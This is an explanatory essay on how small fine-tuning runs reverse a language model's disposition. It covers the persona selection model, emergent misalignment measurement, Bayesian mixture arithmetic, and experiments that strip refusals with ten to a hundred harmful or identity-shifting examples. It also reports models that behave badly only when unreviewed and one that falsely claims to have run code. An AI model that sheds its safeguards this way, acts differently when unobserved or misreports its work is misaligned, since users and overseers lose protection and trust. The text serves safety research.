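# How small amounts of fine-tuning reverse a language model's disposition

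## How a language model gets its character, and what it would mean to switch it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to make chat assistants with a recognizable disposition. The assistants answer politely, help with most tasks and decline requests for things like instructions to build a bomb. Fine-tuning means training such a finished model again on a chosen, usually small, set of examples, which businesses do to adapt it to their own products. Since 2023 researchers have found that fine-tuning on very little data can also undo the disposition. A handful of harmful examples can remove the habit of refusing, and examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure computer code, can lead to malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A few hundred good examples can then appear to restore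 the original disposition.

Changes this quick and broad suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model little and mostly brings out a different character that it could already imitate.

### Characters in the training text

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token well. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the conditional probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and repeats. Researchers call a model that has had only this training a base model.

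A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well, because what people write depends on who they are and what they want. In an invented story, a neighbor asks two siblings whether she may double her dose of painkillers. Marta is a careful pharmacist, while Theo brags and cuts corners. If the story breaks off after "Marta put down her cup and said", a good model gives high probability to a warning, perhaps with a question about the neighbor's other medicines. If it breaks off after "Theo laughed and said", something like "I always take four" becomes likely. The model's weights, and whatever information about painkillers they contain, are the same in both cases. Only the speaker differs, so the model needs some internal representation of what each speaker is like to predict both lines well. A character with consistent traits that the model can simulate is called a persona.

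Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early general version of the claim: a model can infer from text the properties of the agent likely to have written it, and its representation of those properties then influences the text it generates. Shanahan and colleagues add that the model need not settle on one character. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. If a user asks the model to reveal the object at the end of the game, then regenerates the answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. Similarly, a conversation usually leaves several characters possible, some more likely than others. "Switching" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because what could change is how much weight each character gets, and that can change by degrees.

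### From predictor to Assistant

A base model can serve as a rough assistant with no further training. Someone gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", with a preamble or some sample exchanges in which the Assistant is helpful, and the model continues the Assistant's lines as it would continue Marta's. One early prompt used fourteen sample conversations. The Assistant is still just a character in a script, and a different preamble would produce a different character.

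Post-training makes the character stick without the preamble. Much of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply the answers they want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights at the start and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt sᵢ (the developer's standing instructions), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Training searches for the change to the weights that makes the target answers most probable. The formula has no term for character, intention or safety. With ten examples and billions of weights, many different changes would fit the ten answers equally well but lead to different behavior on other prompts. The puzzle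 behind all the experiments is why training arrives at a change that alters the model's conduct so widely.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that this provides much less information than supervised fine-tuning, because the model receives a single number per answer instead of every word of a target answer.

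Many experiments change the weights with a low-rank adapter, which takes less computing power than training all of them. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA (up to a scaling factor), where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The number of columns in B is the rank. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba used in much of this research, the internal width is 5,120. A square matrix of that size holds about 26 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction to it holds 10,240 and a rank-32 correction about 328,000. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced broad misalignment in this model at both ranks. A correction this small has little room for new knowledge, which is a reason to suspect that fine-tuning reuses something already in the network, though not necessarily a character.

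### The persona selection model

The best-known account of the assistant as a character is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate diverse personas, based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. In their view, post-training then draws out and refines one such persona, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this character.

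Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, makes the bolder claim that post-training refines the Assistant roughly within the space of existing personas. Training may make the Assistant more knowledgeable or more helpful, but it remains a human-like character that the network enacts. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* describes this as a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Pretraining supplies the hypotheses, and each training example shifts weight toward those that predicted it, much as evidence does in Bayesian statistics. A spread of hypotheses remains after post-training, and the wording of a prompt can narrow it further.

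Marks and colleagues also allow that a model may learn new abilities in post-training, such as the syntax for operating software tools, and that the Assistant may not be one coherent character in every context. They say they are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI system does. These allowances are sensible, but each makes the account harder to refute.

They do not claim that the idea is original. Besides Andreas and Shanahan and colleagues, they credit the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025), Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) and Steven Byrnes (2024). Shanahan and colleagues had taken the picture of a simulator and its characters from janus, but their paper deals with base models and how a prompt brings out one character or another. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which a prompt does not, so the claim that training also works by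 picking out characters goes a step further.

Persona switching applies that step to the small fine-tuning runs that come after post-training. It is the hypothesis that such a run mainly changes which already learned persona the Assistant resembles. This requires that the personas existed before the fine-tuning, and that the fine-tuning left them largely intact while changing which one the Assistant resembles. Evidence can support or weaken each claim separately.

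### How researchers measure a disposition

Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, set the pattern for most later tests. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended, harmless-looking questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would wish for if it had one wish. Because the model draws its words at random, one answer is weak evidence, so researchers sample many answers to each question, commonly at temperature 1, which means drawing tokens with the probabilities that the model assigns. A second language model then grades every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and again for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Fine-tuning can also make a model incoherent, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains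 that the coherence threshold is needed because gibberish and refusals may score low on alignment without being harmful. The misalignment rate is the share of answers counted as misaligned.

The test for misaligned answers is much less standardized than it looks. The choice of questions alone can change the result severalfold. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues reported 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Instructions to the grader also vary. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, let the grader set an answer aside as a refusal or as stray code, while the much shorter instructions in *Semantic Containment* allow only a number. Dubiński and colleagues also drop incoherent answers from the total before computing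 a rate, and in one variant they raise the coherence cutoff from 50 to 99. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the rest are misaligned, the rate is 20% with the incoherent answers dropped and 12% with them kept.

Other studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues count only malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so an expressed wish for more power does not qualify. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, report average alignment scores instead of a rate. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, mainly report an average "evilness" score over hundreds of prompts from real chatbot users. Qi and colleagues, who studied the loss of refusals, sent requests that were themselves harmful.

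| Study | Prompts | Answers to each | Grader | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 8 open-ended questions | 50, temperature 1 | GPT-4o mini | Share under 30 for alignment and over 50 for coherence |
| Dubiński and colleagues | The same 8, plus altered versions | 100, temperature 1 | GPT-4o | Share under 30 for alignment, after dropping incoherent answers |
| Costa and Vicente | The same 8 | 30 | GPT-4o | Average alignment, 0 to 100 |
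| Wang and colleagues | 44 questions | Sampled, with incoherent answers drawn again | GPT-4o with a stricter rubric | Share showing malice or promoting illegal or unethical acts |
| Li and colleagues | 822 user prompts that allow an evil answer | 1, always taking the likeliest token | GPT-5.4 | Average evilness, 0 to 100 |
| Qi and colleagues | 330 harmful requests | 1, temperature 0 | GPT-4 | Average harmfulness, 1 to 5, and share scoring 5 |

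The graders are imperfect too. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with the grader's at about 0.6, which they take as a sign that the grader is reliable. That correlation seems high enough for comparing large groups of answers but rather low for trusting any single score. Nadaf found that a grader using the usual rubric returned only about ten different values, so a cutoff at 30 mostly measures how often the grader gave one particular score. A rate of 20% in one study and 40% in another therefore does not show that the second model is worse. The meaningful comparison is within a study, between the fine-tuned model and a control given the same questions and scored by the same grader.

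### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A model that no longer refuses requests will answer harmful ones, but it may otherwise be pleasant. OpenAI builds such "helpful-only" models for research by teaching them to follow instructions without safety training. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that was rewarded during training for answering every query. It scored 7% on their misalignment questions because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general malice.

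A malicious model, by contrast, gives harmful answers to harmless requests. When someone asks for ways to earn money, for example, it might recommend robbing a bank. Rao and colleagues also tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. They concluded that emergent misalignment leaves the handling of harmful questions largely unchanged. This evidence comes from one model family and mostly one kind of training data, but together with the helpful-only result it suggests that a model can lose its refusals without becoming malicious, and can become malicious while mostly keeping its refusals.

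A model can also take on a different but harmless identity. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states.

Persona switching fits some of these changes better than others. A model that speaks as if it were in the nineteenth century has switched personas almost by definition. Whether a model that turns malicious has done so is disputed. Lost refusals are the weakest evidence of a new character, since an assistant that grants every request could be the same assistant minus one rule. The persona selection model can describe that change too, as a shift toward an Assistant who complies with everything. But if an account can redescribe any outcome, the evidence for it has to come from predictions that rival accounts don't make.

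### The rival explanations

One rival explanation is that post-training adds only shallow safety habits to the base model. On this view, the habits affect little more than the format and first few words of an answer, and almost any further training wears them away. Li and colleagues argue that a change of persona isn't needed to explain how bad behavior generalizes. They say it generalizes to new prompts in proportion to how similar the model's representations of those prompts and the training prompts were before fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct, so that all of them become cruder and less stable.

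Some of these explanations can be true together. Costa and Vicente expect their damage to occur alongside a shift in the Assistant's character, and a thin layer could account for lost refusals while something else accounts for malice. So when a small set of examples reverses a model's disposition, we have to ask separately for each kind of change whether the Assistant has moved toward a character already present from pretraining, or whether one of the simpler explanations fits the facts at least as well.

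## What the theory of stored characters predicts about speed and breadth

The theory of persona switching is easier to test when it is stated mathematically. Its strictest version, which Marks and colleagues call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, treats training examples as literal Bayesian evidence. If this view were right, a few lines of probability theory would be enough to calculate how fast a character can change and which other traits change with it.

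### A mixture of characters

Suppose the model has a fixed stock of characters, numbered k. Character k has a weight w_k, and would reply to a prompt x with the answer y with probability p_k(y|x). The model's own probability for the answer is the weighted average

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y\mid x)$$

The characters' weights add up to 1, and after post-training the Assistant has nearly all the weight. For each training example, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's weight by the probability that character gave to the answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The functions p_k don't change, which is the formal version of the claim that fine-tuning leaves the characters intact.

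To compare a malicious character M with the Assistant A, divide one new weight by the other. The rescaling cancels, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log_2\frac{w'_M}{w'_A}=\log_2\frac{w_M}{w_A}+\log_2\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{p_A(y\mid x)}$$

Evidence is measured here in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. In an invented example, M starts at odds of one to a million, which puts it about 20 bits behind A. Each training answer is 100 tokens long, and M predicts it better than A does by 0.05 bits per token, which means M typically gives each token a probability about 3.5% higher. Over 100 tokens, this tiny advantage adds up to 5 bits, which multiplies M's odds by 32.

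| Training examples | M's lead in bits | M's share of the two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | −10 | 0.1% |
| 3 | −5 | 3% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 30 | All but about a billionth |

Evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but nearly all the visible change occurs between the third and fifth examples. Breadth follows from the same formula, because w_k does not depend on the prompt. Ten answers about code therefore also raise M's weight for questions about cooking or marriage, and M's other traits appear along with it.

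### How many bits ten examples contain

Ten examples can contain enough information to teach a model something. Ten answers of this length contain a thousand tokens. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-rank adapters by an AI company, supervised fine-tuning provides roughly one bit of information per token, so these answers provide about a thousand bits. In the invented case, only 50 of those bits need to be about who is speaking.

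Rewards are far poorer. If an answer earns a yes with probability q, the reward carries on average

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely and only 0.08 bits when one answer in a hundred succeeds. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones would therefore take about 20 rewards even if every one of them were perfectly informative. Thinking Machines apply the same count to a training run on 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, and get at most 320,000 bits for the whole run, however long the answers were. Reinforcement learning has a further handicap, which is that it can only reward answers the model already gives. A character with a weight of one in a million would almost never turn up to be rewarded.

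Reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment and quickly change a model's abilities, even though it supplies little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that a few bits are enough when they all concern the behavior in question and the required change is close to what the model already does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. With reinforcement learning, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Updates this small did not work with supervised fine-tuning, which has to absorb much more information. Since 26 bytes are too few to teach arithmetic, the model must have had the skill already, but this does not show that models also store characters.

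The number of bits needed also depends on the base model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The same datasets needed quite different amounts of storage in different base models, and even the ranking of the datasets by storage changed. Whether a given amount of data counts as "very little" therefore depends on what the particular model can already do.

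### Evidence from prompts and steering

Most tests of the Bayesian picture concern in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. They reproduced in-context learning in small networks trained on artificial text.

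Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to bad behavior. They split a model into an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. If each sentence of a prompt favors the bad component by at least β, they proved, then a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

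sentences can bring the model's behavior to within a margin ε of the bad component's. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models. Converted to bits, the bad component started 26 to 43 bits behind, and each sentence supplied 7 to 29 bits. A chat model with 13 billion weights turned disagreeable after about three sentences. The real deficit was therefore larger than the 20 bits invented above, but each sentence also supplied more evidence. They also saw hints that post-training makes bad behavior both rarer and easier to tell apart from good behavior, which would partly cancel the protection. These figures are rough because nobody can extract the true bad component, so a model fine-tuned to behave badly was used in its place. Any probability distribution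 can also be split into a better and a worse part, so the algebra applies to characters only if the parts are stable and distinct.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the sum of log-odds directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. At the same time they steered the model, adding a multiple m of a direction linked to that persona to its internal activity. With N examples, their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

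$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where b is the starting point, the other letters are fitted constants, and α is unrelated to the weight in Wolf's formula. Steering adds a constant, as if it had changed the persona's prior weight, and examples add evidence on top. The formula predicted the model's behavior on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, including the sudden flips.

The exponent corrects the worked example by making each further example count for less. If the evidence for M grew with the square root of the number of examples, M would need 16 examples to draw level, and after ten it would still be 4 bits behind. The change would still be quick, but the figure of four examples is not a forecast.

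These experiments don't change the model's weights, so they only show that the theory holds for prompts. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on text from five artificial sources, fine-tuned them on one source, and used in-context learning to estimate what had changed. A little fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior probabilities the networks assigned to the sources but mostly preserved their knowledge of each source, while more fine-tuning changed both. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior probability of unsafe behavior than the base version, but enough examples in a prompt still elicited it.

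This is about the best formal support for persona switching, but it is limited. Non-Bayesian formulas fitted the data about equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

### Predictions that can fail

The mixture leads to six predictions about small fine-tuning runs. The table compares them with the three rival explanations: shallow safety habits, Li and colleagues' similarity account, and the damage to characters proposed by Costa and Vicente.

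| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Rivals that also predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change | The model learns behavior it has never shown just as fast | Shallow habits, for lost refusals; similarity |
| Change in traits never trained | Side effects have no link to any kind of person | Similarity, in proportion to how alike the prompts are; damage, in part |
| Dependence on what an example implies about its author | The same answers do equal harm when the prompt makes them innocent | Similarity, in part, since the prompt has changed |
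| Reuse of existing features | New features carry the bad behavior | Similarity |
| Resemblance to prompting | Examples in a prompt bring out different traits from training on them | Similarity, in part |
| Easy reversal | Good examples repair only the topics they cover | Shallow habits |

Speed is weak evidence in ordinary experiments. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five versions of Qwen3-8B that behaved badly only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. They then fine-tuned these models and well-behaved controls on 450 open examples of the bad behavior, updating a random 5% of the weights. In all five cases, the model with the hidden habit learned to behave badly everywhere faster than its control. The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B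 sometimes falsely claims to have run code, and training 5% of an adapter produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

So a model learns a behavior faster if it already shows that behavior in some contexts. But the gap closed when Kane and colleagues trained too large a share of the weights, and most studies of emergent misalignment train a whole adapter or the whole model. The failure with anger is also hard to explain with a simple theory of stored characters, because the internet contains a lot of writing by angry people. A defender can reply that post-training had left an angry Assistant with very little weight. That may be right, but supporting it requires measuring that weight before fine-tuning.

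The same problem affects predictions about breadth. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one among the model's stored characters. If both would write a given piece of insecure code with equal probability, training on it leaves their ratio unchanged, and the model should turn careless. It should turn malicious only if malicious programmers would be more likely than careless ones to write the examples. If each example favored malice by 2 bits, a factor of four, five examples would make up the difference. Without estimates of the starting ratio and the evidence per example, the theory can fit either outcome after the fact. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

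A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that an example's effect depends on what it implies about its author. If a user explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful Assistant would supply it, just as a malicious one would. The two probabilities in the formula are then about equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is about zero and the example provides almost no evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. If fine-tuning taught only shallow habits, there would be no reason to expect the user's request to make this difference.

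To test whether fine-tuning reuses existing features, researchers need to find those features before fine-tuning begins, as Nadaf set out to do. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) offers a proof that a base model with the training data in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model, given unlimited computing resources. Because the proof does not rely on stored characters, the two models' agreement on the trained task is not evidence for them, though agreement on traits that the examples never showed would be.

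The rival theories differ most clearly in their predictions about reversal. In the worked example, the odds favor M by 30 bits after ten bad examples. Six equally informative good examples bring the odds back to even, and ten return them to their starting point. M remains in the model's stock of characters throughout, so it could return. If fine-tuning has instead made all the characters cruder, as Costa and Vicente propose, a few good answers might restore the Assistant's manners, but the model should still be worse at playing other people.

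### Why training might reuse characters anyway

Gradient descent, which changes the network's weights, differs from Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule counts each example once, while developers often train on the same examples several times and choose the size of each step. The two also differ more deeply in how they treat the mixture. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a score behind each w_k. Each example then changes that score in proportion to r_k − w_k, where r_k is the weight that Bayes' rule would assign after the example. For M, with a weight of one in a million and an advantage of 32 to 1, this difference is only about 0.00003. Changes to the Assistant's own way of answering are multiplied by a factor close to 1. At first, then, training would mostly change how the Assistant answers and hardly raise M's weight. Real networks have no separate score for each character, and common optimizers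 enlarge small gradients, so this calculation does not settle what happens in practice. Still, the speed of Bayesian updating does not by itself establish the speed of fine-tuning.

There is an exact link for one kind of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original distribution. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible result is the original model updated on the reward. In the notation of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), it is

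$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where π₀ is the original model, r the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model plays the part of the prior and the reward that of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, which suggests that short runs may behave similarly. But the theorem describes the optimum, which training may never reach, and it applies to whole texts. It does not require that the prior consist of characters.

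Marks and colleagues consider strict conditioning somewhat too strong, and their reasons for expecting training to reuse personas are less formal. One is that post-training may mostly elicit abilities the model already has. For instance, a base model can write good code but often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common in its training text. They concede that the evidence is mixed. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, yet small models seem to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Eliciting an ability is also hard to distinguish from teaching one because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, both can improve accuracy as the data grows.

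Their other reason is simplicity. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate people with many different goals and beliefs, and post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly take part. Adapting that ability is easier than building a new agent alongside it, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This seems a good argument that training reuses what the model already has, and it should be stronger for a run of a hundred examples than for the whole of post-training. It is a weaker argument that fine-tuning switches the model to a different character, because a malicious model might be a modified Assistant rather than a stored villain.

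Marks and colleagues' evidence against the strict view comes from post-trained models. In one experiment, a user's message announced a coin flip to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a request for a program to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model leaned toward the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near even odds. Pure prediction does not explain this lean, because coin flips don't depend on the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices the model writes, which would be consistent with the persona account but not with strict conditioning.

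Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. The new features often relate to refusal, false information or the markers that divide a chat into turns. If post-training creates part of the mechanism for refusing, fine-tuning could remove refusals by disabling that part, without changing the model's character.

All of this could change as developers spend more on post-training. Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation argument to weaken, because longer training has more opportunity to teach new behavior and create goals that belong to no persona. The simplicity argument might hold as long as a human-like character can do the task, but fail for tasks such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data. The forecast is complicated by text about earlier chatbots, which enters the next round of pretraining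 and gives later models a ready-made AI character to build on. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression and leave open whether it will last.

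## Experiments that remove refusals with ten to a hundred examples

Refusal was the first part of the Assistant's disposition that researchers reversed with very little data. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Later studies repeated the result on much newer models and investigated why refusal is so easy to remove.

### The founding experiments

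Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, going through the set five times. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training set, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
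|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples of an obedient identity (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

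For Llama, five passes over ten examples amounted to five updates of the weights. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than 20 cents, while the original safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. Another ninety examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers by only three percentage points. The mixture-of-characters account predicts that nearly all the visible change will come from the first few examples, but so does any account in which the rate quickly nears its ceiling.

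The ten identity examples contained nothing harmful. They gave the model a new name and the role of a perfectly obedient agent, and showed it carrying out requests in that role. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes through the examples, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. This looks like direct evidence for persona switching, because the examples taught the model almost nothing except a new identity.

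Qi and colleagues tested these models with the system prompt used in training, which announced the new identity, and put each harmful request in the same format as the training requests. The prompt alone had not broken the original models' refusals, so the training clearly mattered. But the models may have learned to obey only when that prompt was present, and their behavior as the ordinary Assistant may have changed much less. A second test with a neutral prompt would have helped show whether the change extended beyond the training prompt.

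Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals less. One pass through Alpaca or Dolly, which are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, made both models more compliant with harmful requests. Refusals consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered some categories better. If fine-tuning switched the models to a single character indifferent to harm, we might expect refusals to weaken more evenly, though those that were weaker to begin with would still fail first.

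Qi and colleagues also tried mixing safe examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, into the fine-tuning data. With 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 safe examples, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. For the identity set, 10 safe examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, 250 lowered it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. In the strict Bayesian picture, 100 safe examples would cancel 100 equally informative harmful ones and leave the rate at its original 1.8%. It was 23.0% instead, so either a refusal is weaker evidence than a harmful answer or fine-tuning doesn't simply add up evidence.

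### Measurements on newer models

In *TamperBench*, the largest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model and attack, they tried about 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

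Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some had weak refusals to begin with, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. Larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

The limit on lost ability matters because a model that has lost too much may agree to help with something dangerous without being able to. Without the limit, one type of attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. But attacks that stay within the limit can still defeat the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open model gpt-oss, describes further training that brought refusals close to 0% while the model kept its abilities. Microsoft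 (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a single request weakened refusals across many kinds of harm in 15 open models. The models must already have had some tendency to comply for the rewards to have any effect.

The evidence on harmless data has become less clear since 2023. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on school math, science questions and reading comprehension, then asked them 1,840 safety questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and recovered later. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started, one smaller model ended safer, and only the smallest became more harmful on average.

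Hossain and colleagues found that harmless data raised harmfulness, but they picked the worst configuration from each search. Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at the final checkpoint, which a developer would usually keep because it does the task best. The 2023 figures come from a single pass, close to the point where the newer models were most harmful.

Some of the apparent damage may be grading error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a safety question with a single letter, and an automatic grader marked many of these replies as unsafe. The claim that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model unsafe therefore seems too general, but fine-tuning on harmful examples has done so in every model family researchers have tried.

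### The first few words of an answer

Shallow safety habits, one of the rival explanations, would account for this fragility. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, someone who begins to decline usually goes on declining, so the base model could already finish a refusal that had been started for it.

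Safety training can exploit this. If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{2\ldots n}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make a full harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model very unlikely to begin one. The probability of continuing a harmful answer once it has begun can stay as it was in the base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time.

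The two usual methods of post-training do little to prevent this. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so there is little to penalize.

Fine-tuning quickly removes refusals that depend on only a few tokens. The chat model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so training on such answers produces a large error on those tokens and a large change to the weights. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

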